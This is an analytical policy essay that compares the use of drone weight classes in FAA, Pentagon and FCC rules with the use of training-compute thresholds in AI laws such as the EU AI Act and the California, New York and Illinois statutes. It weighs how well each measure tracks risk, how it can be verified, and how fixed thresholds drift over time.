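Showing compliance takes more work because someone must develop a test method that the FAA accepts, and the manufacturer must use it and submit a declaration. Even ASSURE's researchers had trouble defining what to measure. Their plan for the follow-up study, *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation*, calls transferred energy "difficult to quantify", so they compared the drone's energy before impact with the forces on the body.

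Many companies and ASSURE still thought the limits were too strict. ASSURE wanted the FAA to use injury measures from car safety. The European Union's aviation regulator suggested allowing an energy transfer of 80 J. The FAA rejected this because Europe's class of drones with that limit also had to meet design requirements that Categories 2 and 3 lacked.

DJI and others objected to the 0.55-pound limit in Category 1. The number came from the task force, whose members had wanted to exclude this use of it. The FAA replied that it had also relied on a later advisory committee and its own analysis, and that heavier drones could still qualify under the other categories. It agreed that drones do not behave like rigid debris, but it kept the weight limit because it wanted one category that pilots could use without special equipment or paperwork. Boeing suggested adding an energy limit to Category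 1. The FAA answered that pilots can weigh a drone themselves, whereas an energy limit would require a way to show that the drone complied.

### Faster drones under 500 grams

Small drones have become faster since 2015, and many now weigh just under 250 grams. *A Risk-Based Analysis of Lightweight Drones* (Savas, 2025) examined 62 commercial models under 500 grams to see whether the 250-gram line still separates harmless drones from dangerous ones. Savas used weights and top speeds, mostly manufacturers' figures, for the calculations and did no crash tests. He assumed that each drone was rigid and passed all its energy into the chest of a 70 kg man through a contact area 2 centimeters wide.

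The study used four measures: impact energy; the Blunt Criterion, which compares that energy with what the body can absorb; the Viscous Criterion, which reflects how fast and how far the chest is compressed; and the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (fatal). Savas took 14.9 J as the threshold for serious injury, 25 J as the upper limit for a "harmless" drone and 33.9 J as the threshold for severe injury.

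Most drones under 250 grams stayed below 25 J, but some of the faster ones approached or exceeded the thresholds. By the kinetic energy formula, a 249-gram drone reaches 14.9 J at 11 m/s, 25 J at about 14 m/s and 33.9 J at 16.5 m/s. Savas classified 23 of the 62 models as low risk, 20 as medium and 19 as high, and recommended keeping the 250-gram cutoff for now while adding classes based on energy.

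The energy figures are more reliable than the risk classes. Because the body and contact area are the same for every drone, the other three measures depend only on impact energy, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The high-risk class is also hard to reproduce. It requires an injury score of 6, which corresponds to an impact energy of nearly 1,400 J under the published formula and units. A 500-gram drone would have to fly at about 74 m/s (166 miles per hour) to reach that energy.

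Savas also left out falls, on which the task force based its whole calculation. The task force's 250-gram drone lands with 78 J, three times Savas's limit for a harmless drone. Even with DJI's drag coefficient, it lands with 25 J. These figures overstate the injury because real drones are not rigid. But the finding that most drones under 250 grams are harmless applies only to level flight at top speed.

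### Where weight works as a proxy

The lines between the military groups fall at much higher energies. All the drones in ASSURE's follow-up study would be in Group 1 by weight. A 20-pound drone at that group's limit of 100 knots carries about 12,000 J, or 150 times the task force's 80 J. At their maximum weights and speeds, drones in Groups 2 and 3 carry about 200,000 J and 5 million J. A direct hit at any of these energies would very probably be fatal, so the lines between the groups do not separate survivable impacts from deadly ones. More weight may still increase the danger, because a larger drone can hit more people and may break through roofs that would stop a small one. But the crash tests support weight as a proxy mainly for light drones, and the Pentagon's chart does not divide those.

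Weight works reasonably well for those drones because researchers know how it contributes to injury. When the crash tests contradicted the old fatality estimates, they could trace the difference to the drone's flexible structure and adjust the rules for it without waiting for enough accidents to reveal a pattern.

Weight is also easy to measure before a flight. An owner needs only a scale, and an inspector can repeat the measurement in seconds. Cargo adds weight, so the FAA counts everything attached to the drone from takeoff to landing.

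A software update does not change a drone's weight, so the owner need not weigh it again. An update could raise the drone's top speed, and an increase from 10 to 15 m/s would more than double its kinetic energy in level flight. But if the motors fail, the speed at which the drone falls depends on its weight, its shape and the height of the fall, regardless of its software.

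## Drone hazards that weight does not measure

The evidence for weight as a proxy for risk comes from accidents, in which a drone hits someone because a motor fails or a pilot makes a mistake. People can also use drones to attack or spy on others, and an armed drone can fire at the wrong target. Weight predicts these hazards much less well, and regulators concerned about them have mostly used other criteria.

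### Accidents and attacks

The calculation behind the FAA's 250-gram registration line shows what changes when someone intends the harm. Its figures for the drone's area, the density of people and the share of them outdoors give the chance that a falling drone lands on someone exposed:

0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 = 1.56 × 10⁻⁵

A drone that fails and falls at random has about a 1 in 64,000 chance of hitting someone. An attacker doesn't need the drone to fail and chooses where it goes. If attackers hit the intended person half the time, a strike is about 32,000 times as likely as in a random fall with a drone of the same weight.

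Attackers can also add energy by loading a drone with explosives. In a collision, nearly all the energy comes from the drone's motion, so its weight and speed set an upper limit. A 20-pound drone at 100 knots carries only about 12,000 J of kinetic energy, and even the heaviest and fastest Group 3 drone carries about 5 million J. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million J. A kilogram of explosive can therefore give a Group 1 drone nearly as much energy as the heaviest Group 3 drone, which weighs 66 times as much. The comparison is rough because a blast spreads in all directions, but it shows why the kinetic energy formula is little help in measuring the danger from an armed drone.

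Weight still limits what a drone can carry. A 20-pound drone cannot lift a 100-pound bomb, so a weight threshold would rule out some attacks. But a few pounds of explosive can kill people or wreck a parked aircraft, and a threshold low enough to prevent that would probably also cover most useful drones.

Some measures that prevent accidents may make attacks easier. Reliable motors and accurate navigation reduce crashes, but also help an attacker deliver a payload. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a drone with a good safety record poses little danger of misuse.

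### Small drones in the war in Ukraine

In his July 2025 memorandum, Hegseth credited drones with most of that year's casualties in Ukraine and wanted "lethal small drones" for American units. Harm in war is intended and so isn't misuse, but the fighting shows what light drones can do when someone aims them. TWZ's *Pentagon Just Made A Massive, Long Overdue Shift To Arm Its Troops* (2025) describes small attack drones as being everywhere on both sides. Many are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching live video from the aircraft.

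Hegseth was arguing for more drones, and he did not break the casualties down by the weight of the drone. The number of drones also explains part of the total. TWZ reported that Ukrainian companies were on track to make 2.5 to 3 million in 2025. The casualties suggest that most of the harm can come from aircraft near the bottom of the chart, though they do not show that one small drone is as dangerous as one Reaper, which can carry several missiles. Rules that consider each aircraft separately and are least strict for the lightest are badly suited to a hazard that grows with the number of drones.

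Small drones also let one person attack from much farther away. Benjamin Watson, the general in charge of Marine Corps training, said in April 2025 that a Marine can kill at up to 500 meters with a rifle and can be just as lethal at 15 to 20 kilometers with a drone.

In Operation Spider's Web, in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack some of the world's largest military aircraft at Russian air bases. *Untangling the Spider's Web*, by Air Force lawyers Cane and Liechty, describes how Ukraine smuggled the drones into Russia in large trucks, parked near the bases and launched them. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 strategic bombers and destroyed at least 13 aircraft. American officials gave Reuters a lower estimate at the time, of up to 20 aircraft hit and about 10 destroyed.

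Even the lower estimate is remarkable given that the bombers can weigh more than 100 tons at takeoff. The attack worked because the drones took off close to their targets, surprised the defenders and struck aircraft parked in the open. If weight mattered at all, being light probably helped, contrary to premise 3, because small drones are easier to hide in a truck.

Cane and Liechty recommend defenses for American bases that do not depend on sorting drones by weight. They suggest perimeter patrols and cameras, agreements with local police, and removing sensitive sites from public maps. They also want the military to search the FAA's registration records for anyone who owns an unusual number of drones near a base, and they propose registration at the point of sale to make those records more complete. The 250-gram line would help determine which drones appear in the records, but the warning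 sign would be how many drones someone had and where. The weakness of relying on registration is that people who smuggle drones in trucks are unlikely to register them.

### Weapons that select their own targets

An armed drone can also cause an accident without falling, by attacking the wrong people or attacking when its commander did not want it to. The Pentagon's main policy on this hazard is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its stated purposes include reducing the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements".

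The directive's requirements depend on what a weapon does without a human. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Under the 2023 text, most autonomous weapons need approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development. They need a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

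Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are some autonomous weapons that an operator supervises, such as those that protect a base or a crewed ship from a sudden or massed attack. These supervised weapons are exempt only if they target "materiel", meaning equipment and not people. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt.

Under these criteria, a small drone can need more review than a large one. The Global Hawk is in Group 5, but the directive does not apply to it because it is unarmed. A hand-launched drone in Group 1 would need both senior approvals if it carried explosives and selected human targets by itself. Hegseth drew a similar distinction among small drones in 2025. TWZ reports that the officers he allowed to test them could test autonomous ones in controlled environments, but only if the drones were non-lethal.

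Software changes can also matter, though they leave a drone's weight unchanged. Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it, or if its missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially. The Department of Defense thus reviews a weapon together with its intended use.

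This takes more judgment than weighing a drone, because someone has to decide whether an algorithm differs "substantially" from the old one and whether a weapon's designers intend it to act alone. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that even the term "lethal autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition in international forums. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse categories such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" systems, and warns that this could lead to dangerous oversights.

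The criteria may also become outdated faster than weight limits do. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, so that the policy would keep pace with AI. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it in July, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that it was due in early September. The weight lines in the drone chart, by contrast, appear not to have changed since 2008.

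CSIS, a Washington think tank, also questions whether the individual weapon is the right thing to classify. It wants the Pentagon to treat a whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If software links one drone's camera to another drone's warhead, either drone's weight is a poor measure of how much the combined system does without a human.

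### Cameras, sensors and toy drones

A drone used for surveillance can do harm without colliding with anything. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorizes radio equipment for sale in the United States, added all new foreign-made drones to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Manufacturers cannot get authorization to import or sell new models of listed equipment.

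In June 2026 the FCC (2026) removed "toy drones" from the list, after the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, found that they posed no unacceptable risk. A toy drone must meet all twelve of the department's conditions. Five are numerical limits:

- a takeoff weight of 150 grams
- a horizontal speed of 10 m/s
- a sustained altitude of 300 feet
- a distance of 100 meters from the operator, within line of sight
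- a flight time of 10 minutes

Most of the others concern equipment. The drone must not have a camera, a microphone or other sensors that gather data. It also must not have satellite navigation, a connection to the internet or a phone app, an attachment point for interchangeable payloads, or brushless motors, which are more efficient than the simple motors in cheap toys. Its seller must market it explicitly as a toy, and its maker must not be one of the companies that Congress has singled out, such as DJI.

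The limits on weight and speed keep a toy drone's kinetic energy in level flight to 7.5 J:

½ × 0.15 × 10² = 7.5 J

That is half the 15 J rigid-object impact used in the stricter of the FAA's two injury standards for flight over people. But the department based the exemption on national security rather than injuries, explaining that toy drones lack the "range, endurance, sensing, payload, connectivity, and data collection and storage" to endanger it. McNabb (2026), in *FCC Creates New Toy Drone Exemption While Defining a Low-Risk UAS Category*, reads the decision as an unusually clear public account of which capabilities federal officials consider risky.

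At 135 grams, the DJI Neo meets the weight limit for a toy drone, but it would fail at least five other conditions even if another company made it. It has a 12-megapixel camera, GPS, brushless motors, an 18-minute flight time and a wireless range of several kilometers (Noorali, 2026, *FCC eases drone import rules*). These features disqualify it as a toy but are ordinary for a consumer drone. The Neo is still light enough for the FAA's least restricted category of flight over people.

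A feature that reduces the risk of accidents can increase the risk of misuse. For example, a toy drone is not allowed to have a return-to-home function, which flies a drone back to its starting point. This function can prevent an accident when the control signal fails, but it also requires the drone to know where it is and navigate without a pilot, which makes it more useful for surveillance or attack.

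Other exemptions from the Covered List depend on where a drone comes from. One is for drones the Pentagon has vetted, and another is for drones assembled in the United States with at least 65% American components by value. Two drones with the same weight, camera and speed can therefore be treated differently, which makes sense if officials fear that a foreign manufacturer has tampered with one of them.

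Lists of features can also work poorly. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) asked for comments on banning imports and sales of foreign "military-grade" drones, including models it had already authorized. Only one of the proposal's seven categories was defined by weight, at 55 pounds or more. The others were drones that fly in swarms, drones designed to carry defense equipment, thermal cameras, laser-based sensors (LiDAR), sprayers that can dispense pesticides, and docking stations.

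According to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*, critics objected that the proposal would cover standard equipment for users from sheriffs to farmers. People who stand to lose their equipment are more likely to comment on a ban, so the 98.6% figure is weak evidence of general opinion. The objection is still reasonable, because a thermal camera that can find soldiers at night can also find a lost hiker. Even a feature that tracks a drone's capabilities quite closely may be little help in predicting how its owner will use it.

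### The people under the flight path

The European Union uses weight for its simplest drone rules, but for riskier flights it requires an assessment of the planned operation. Under its 2019 regulation on drone operations, a drone under 25 kg can generally fly without prior authorization if it stays low, within the pilot's sight and away from crowds. Heavier models face stricter limits near people. Operators who want to exceed these limits, such as by flying beyond the pilot's sight, usually need permission from a national aviation authority.

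To get it, they commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a method developed by an international group of aviation regulators. It first assigns a ground risk class based on the drone's largest dimension, its maximum speed and the number of people per square kilometer beneath it, with higher classes meaning greater risk. In version 2.5, a drone over 250 grams that is up to 1 meter across and flies no faster than 25 m/s starts in class 1 if the operator keeps bystanders out of the area below, but in class 7 over a city with more than 50,000 people per square kilometer. A drone up to 40 meters across, as wide as an airliner, starts in only class 3 over an area cleared of bystanders.

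Operators can lower the class by reducing the number of people at risk or softening the impact, for example with a parachute. They then assess the chance of meeting other aircraft. Together, the two results determine how demanding the requirements are for matters such as crew training, maintenance and the drone's design, and how strongly operators must prove that they meet them.

An assessment of the operation can account for where and how well people fly, which mattered far more in Stockwell and Schulman's estimates than the chance that a drone kills someone it hits. It also takes more work, because the operator has to plan the route, find out how many people live or gather along it, and persuade an official. It is still a method for accidents, since it assumes that the drone would hit people only by chance, and someone who plans to attack them will not apply for permission.

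### What the groups leave out

Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service complain that the Pentagon's drone groups leave out automation. The groups also leave out how much a drone costs and how long it should last, which matter when a commander decides whether to risk losing it. In 2023 the House of Representatives tried to sort the Air Force's planned robotic wingmen by price into "expendable", "attritable" (cheap enough to risk in combat) and "exquisite" aircraft. The Air Force opposed fixed cost targets, and Congress dropped the provision.

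The flexibility that others praise may come partly from these omissions. A drone can get new software or sensors and stay in the same group, while other rules cover what the additions do. The Pentagon already links crew qualifications to the groups and uses a separate rule, Directive 3000.09, to govern the approval of autonomous weapons.

Adding automation to the chart could make it less useful for its original purpose. If the Pentagon had placed every fully autonomous weapon in Group 5 and kept the training rules it had before August 2025, the crew of a hand-launched autonomous drone would have needed the highest qualification, which covered flight above 18,000 feet, even though their aircraft might never fly above the treetops. The extra training would have done little to stop the drone from attacking the wrong target. Premise 3 can be true of collisions and false of attacks, surveillance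 or mistaken targeting. A proxy can be judged only against a particular hazard, so anyone defending weight has to specify the hazard first.

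## Training compute as the counterpart of weight

The argument's fourth premise is that AI has a quantity with the same advantages as a drone's weight. Training compute is the leading candidate, and the European Union and several American states have based laws on it.

### Compute thresholds in law at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act has the lowest of these thresholds, at 10^25 FLOP. When a model crosses it or is going to, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Heim and Koessler explain that a developer can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and that the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the number of users.

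Three American states set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law. Illinois followed in early July with SB 315. SB 315 goes further than the other two laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

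| Law | Threshold | Main duties above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Disclose safety information, report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as California | Begins 1 January 2027 |
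| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Begins 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin in 2028 |

The states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with high revenue, but their laws apply to any developer whose models are available to their residents, wherever it is based. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

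The United States had a national compute threshold for about 15 months. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected those models from theft and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order did not repeal any state laws, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

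Congress could override the states, and members of both parties have proposed doing so. In June 2026 a group of House members released a 269-page draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The draft came days after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported in CQ-Roll Call. In July the same group introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Any developer above that threshold would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. Developers that spend more would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and those that spend the most would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

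The bill would bar states from imposing their own duties of this kind. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two committees on 23 July, and the bill had gone no further by early September. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working that month on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws.

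All the thresholds now in law trigger scrutiny rather than limit how large a model may be. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a limit, because it would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to make a written finding about the risk, and so could not suspend a model because of its compute alone. But the power would cover only frontier models, which the bill defines by compute. Under that section, the secretary could not suspend a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, whatever tests of it had found.

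### Models above each threshold

According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations by July 2024. One company had reported that its model, Inflection-2, exceeded 10^25, and outsiders estimated that GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 did too. Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more.

Two years later, "only a handful" of models exceeded 10^26, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number above 10^25 must be larger, since it also includes models between 10^25 and 10^26. In early 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had already predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would end up regulating far more companies and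 systems than it had planned for.

The growth comes mostly from larger training runs. Heim and Koessler put the increase in compute for notable models at about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer who starts at 10^25 reaches 10^26 in about 20 months:

log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years

In 2024 they placed the frontier, meaning the most advanced models of the time, between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Two years of growth at fourfold a year would move that range to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27. Both thresholds are therefore lower relative to the frontier than they were, although the numbers have not changed. The EU's threshold of 10^25 was at the lower edge of the frontier and now probably covers many models well behind it, while 10^26 was beyond the frontier and is now below it.

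The Pentagon's weight thresholds have not shifted in this way. Drone weights do not quadruple every year, so the 55-pound threshold still separates much the same kinds of aircraft as it did in 2008.

### How closely compute tracks risk

Heim and Koessler give several arguments for using compute. The most important is that it tracks risk, and they acknowledge that this is perhaps also the most controversial.

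The evidence is strongest for loss, a model's prediction error. By comparing many training runs, researchers have found regular relationships between compute and loss, known as scaling laws. They usually take this form:

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and L₀ is the error that no amount of compute would remove. Researchers estimate a and b from the data. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error.

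A scaling law resembles the formula for a falling drone's energy but has a weaker basis. The energy formula follows from the laws of motion and will not change, whereas a scaling law is a curve fitted to past training runs, and its constants depend on the data and the training method. Heim and Koessler accept that it could stop holding if developers moved to a different way of building AI.

Loss also predicts some abilities better than others. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly right answers. If they are right, progress would be easier to forecast, but this would not help a regulator much, because some harms are also all or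 nothing. A recipe for a toxin may not work until its one wrong step is corrected. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, though on some of these the usual pattern returned as models grew further.

How much risk a model's capabilities create depends on things outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number and skill of people who want to misuse it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. More capable models can also be more accurate and harder to trick, which reduces some accidents, but people rely on them more, which makes the remaining accidents worse. Heim and Koessler found no data to show which effect is larger. Extra weight has no comparable safety benefit for drones, since a heavier drone of the same design does not hit the ground with less force.

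Although compute is a much worse guide to accidents than weight is to the harm from falling drones, it is probably a better guide to misuse than weight is to drone attacks. Compute correlates, however loosely, with the ability to do difficult things, including things an attacker would want done.

### Measurement and verification

Training compute is easy to calculate from the developer's records. Researchers and the industry have not settled on a single method, but LawAI argued in 2025 that this rarely matters, because a developer's compute is usually far above or below a threshold and the developer knows which. The EU's allowance of 30% error fits that argument. An error that size would be far too large for a drone's weight, but a frontier model can use ten times as much compute as a model from two years earlier.

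The larger difference from weight is that nobody can measure training compute by examining the finished product. An inspector who has a copy of a model can count its parameters, but the file contains no reliable record of how much text the developer trained it on, so two models of identical size can differ tenfold in training compute. The inspector has to trust documents or find somebody else who saw the training.

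Heim and Koessler suggest that the cloud provider that supplied the chips could check a developer's reported training compute. The provider can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or methods. The check would therefore reveal few secrets, whereas checking a claim about capability may require access to the model itself. This works best when the developer and the provider are separate companies. Google trains models in its own data centers, so it would be checking its own figure, and a regulator would need its own auditors.

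Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, so that each provider would see only part of it. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, considers this a minor problem because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. That seems right for large public companies. The argument is weaker for foreign governments, and it will weaken for everyone if an equally capable model costs less a few years later.

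### Knowing the figure before training

A developer can estimate compute before training begins, because large runs use tens of thousands of chips and companies plan them in detail to control the cost. The regulator can therefore learn about a model while it is still being planned, and the developer can secure its computers before there is a model to steal. California's law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, accordingly covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model.

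A manufacturer knows a drone's maximum takeoff weight before the drone first flies, just as a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training it. Having this information early matters more for AI, because someone could steal a model, or its developer could use it internally, before any public release, whereas a drone in a workshop is harmless. Capability can't be tested until the model exists, and the number of users is unknown until after release.

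### Sparing small developers

Training compute costs money in proportion to its amount, so a threshold in FLOP is roughly a threshold in dollars. Clark worked out the price in March 2024. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips that performed 2 × 10^15 operations a second at most, reached 40% of that speed, and rented for $2 an hour. One chip then performs:

2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour

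A run of 10^26 operations takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs about $69 million. He added 50% for bugs and failed attempts, which gives about $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25. He noted that very few companies had spent $100 million on one run, but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including Mistral in France. Heim and Koessler's figures of $70 million for 10^26 and $7 million for 10^25 cover only the final run.

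At these prices, no university laboratory or new startup would cross either threshold by accident. The 250-gram line for drones had a similar effect, since the lightest drones were mostly cheap and their owners were the least willing to do paperwork. But the cost of reaching a compute threshold falls as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a dollar buys 2.7 times as much after three years, and their $70 million run would cost $26 million.

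The text the New York State Senate published originally covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. As compute prices fell, a growing number of models above 10^26 operations would have been exempt. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version dropped the price test and adopted California's definition.

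### What compute should decide

Heim and Koessler argue that compute should be used only to select models for testing, and that the test results should determine the safeguards. Some precautions, such as protection against theft, could start when a model crosses the compute threshold, as long as the developer may drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute. A small model that screens job applicants can discriminate as badly as a large one, so hiring rules should depend on how the model is used. Copyright and privacy problems arise with general-purpose models of every size. Liability for harm already done should depend on the harm.

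The FAA's 250-gram registration rule used weight in this limited way, but the Pentagon went further and set crew qualifications by group. If Heim and Koessler are right, the registration rule is the better precedent for AI.

The state laws stay mostly within this limit, because they require disclosure, reports and a safety framework that the developer writes. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks could go beyond the limit, because that duty applies to every model above the threshold unless the developer rebuts the presumption. Heim and Koessler suggested that the EU's detailed code of practice make the safeguards depend on test results.

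### Dean Ball's criticism

Dean Ball, a policy writer, rejected even this modest role in the spring of 2024. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he borrowed the political scientist James C. Scott's idea that governments impose simple measures on complicated activities to manage them. Ball thought compute thresholds were such a measure for AI and would not last, because compute is a cost.

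Ball contrasted compute thresholds with American banking rules that become stricter as a bank acquires more capital. Those rules have their own problems, but banks generally want to grow, whereas AI developers want to get the same results with less compute, regardless of the law. Startups and Chinese companies have to use compute efficiently because they have few chips, and the largest companies can save millions of dollars from tiny improvements. A compute threshold gives all of them another reason to use less.

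Drone makers also try to save weight, both because a lighter drone flies longer on the same battery and because staying under 250 grams can avoid regulation. Halving a drone's weight reduces the energy with which it hits the ground, so a maker who avoids the rule this way also removes much of the danger, but a developer who halves training compute by finding a better algorithm still has an equally capable model.

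Ball's examples are less convincing than this general point. He cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one eighteenth as many parameters. But training compute depends on parameters multiplied by training tokens, so a model with an eighteenth of the parameters takes just as much compute if it is trained on eighteen times as much text. He also mentions rumors that OpenAI had shrunk the models it served to customers by 80% to 90%, which would mainly reduce the cost of running them. His stronger example is Sakana AI, a Japanese company that combined existing open models into one that scored better than any of them. This took very little compute because Sakana trained nothing from scratch.

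### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

The size of the problem depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then an ability that takes C₀ today will take this much after t years:

C = C₀ / r^t

Suppose r is 3 and the ability takes 10^26 FLOP today:

- after one year, 3.3 × 10^25
- after two years, 1.1 × 10^25
- after three years, 3.7 × 10^24

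If a model has to meet the American states' requirements today, an equally capable model would fall outside them almost immediately, and another would fall outside the EU's in a little over two years.

Threefold is a round number close to published estimates. The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, for both language models and image classification. At that rate, the compute requirement halves four times in three years, falling by a factor of 16 to 6.3 × 10^24. It falls below the EU's threshold after two and a half years, about five months later than at the threefold rate.

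These rates are separate from the fall in the price of using AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of using a finished model to reach a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. Putting 13 into the formula instead of 3 would give 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP after three years, about 80 times too low.

The cost of training an equally capable model does fall faster than the compute it needs, because chips improve too. With threefold algorithmic progress and Heim and Koessler's estimate for chips, their $70 million run would cost about $1 million after three years:

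$70 million / (27 × 2.7) ≈ $1 million

So the developers who fall below the threshold would include many that could never have afforded the original model.

Ball saw two ways for regulators to respond, and he disliked both. They could keep raising the threshold to stay at the frontier, so that the rules applied only to the largest companies. He thought the rules would add little there, because those companies already tested their models seriously, while smaller companies would soon reach the same abilities without supervision. Or regulators could leave the threshold at 10^26 and eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight at great expense. The projection of more than 200 models by 2030 gives some support to his second forecast, though the states' revenue tests will keep many developers out of the most demanding tier.

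### The published defence

Transformer's article appeared that autumn, after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and computation. A year later he signed SB 53, which set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

The article defends compute thresholds as a way to catch dangerous abilities that no model has yet but that some model may soon acquire, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so a new dangerous ability would probably appear in such models first. In its view, regulators should set the threshold just above the compute used to train existing models and require tests of any model that crosses it. If the tests find nothing alarming, regulators can raise the threshold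 before the next generation.

Transformer also addressed what critics could use instead of compute. Judging models directly by their dangerous abilities requires testing, which is slow and expensive. Without a cheap filter, every startup would have to test every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly be dangerous. Other cheap filters, such as the number of users, correlate less well with ability, and many are unavailable until after release.

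Ball and Transformer are partly talking about different periods. A high threshold can catch an ability when it first appears in the largest models, but not as it spreads to smaller ones, a problem the article expressly leaves aside. A regulator who learns in 2027 that a new model can help with a biological weapon has gained perhaps two or three years to prepare before much smaller training runs produce the same ability. That time is useful, especially if it goes into defenses that work regardless of which model an attacker uses. But if the goal is to keep dangerous models under supervision permanently, a fixed threshold will fail fairly quickly.

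They also disagree less about policy than their titles suggest. Ball would still accept reporting requirements at "frontier compute" levels, and reporting is most of what the American state laws require. His objection applies more to the EU's duties and to licensing proposals. His confidence in the large companies is the weaker part of his argument, because a regulator can hardly know whether a company's tests were serious without seeing the results.

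### Training on a stronger model's outputs

A developer can also save compute by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one, but the laws mostly do not count that compute toward the smaller model's total.

The EU's method counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, but not the computation used to train the model that generates it. Suppose a teacher model with 1 trillion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens of text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on that text adds about 1.8 × 10^23. The total is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the EU's threshold, even if the teacher took more than 10^26 to train. The student will usually be weaker than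 its teacher, but it could easily be stronger than one would expect from its total.

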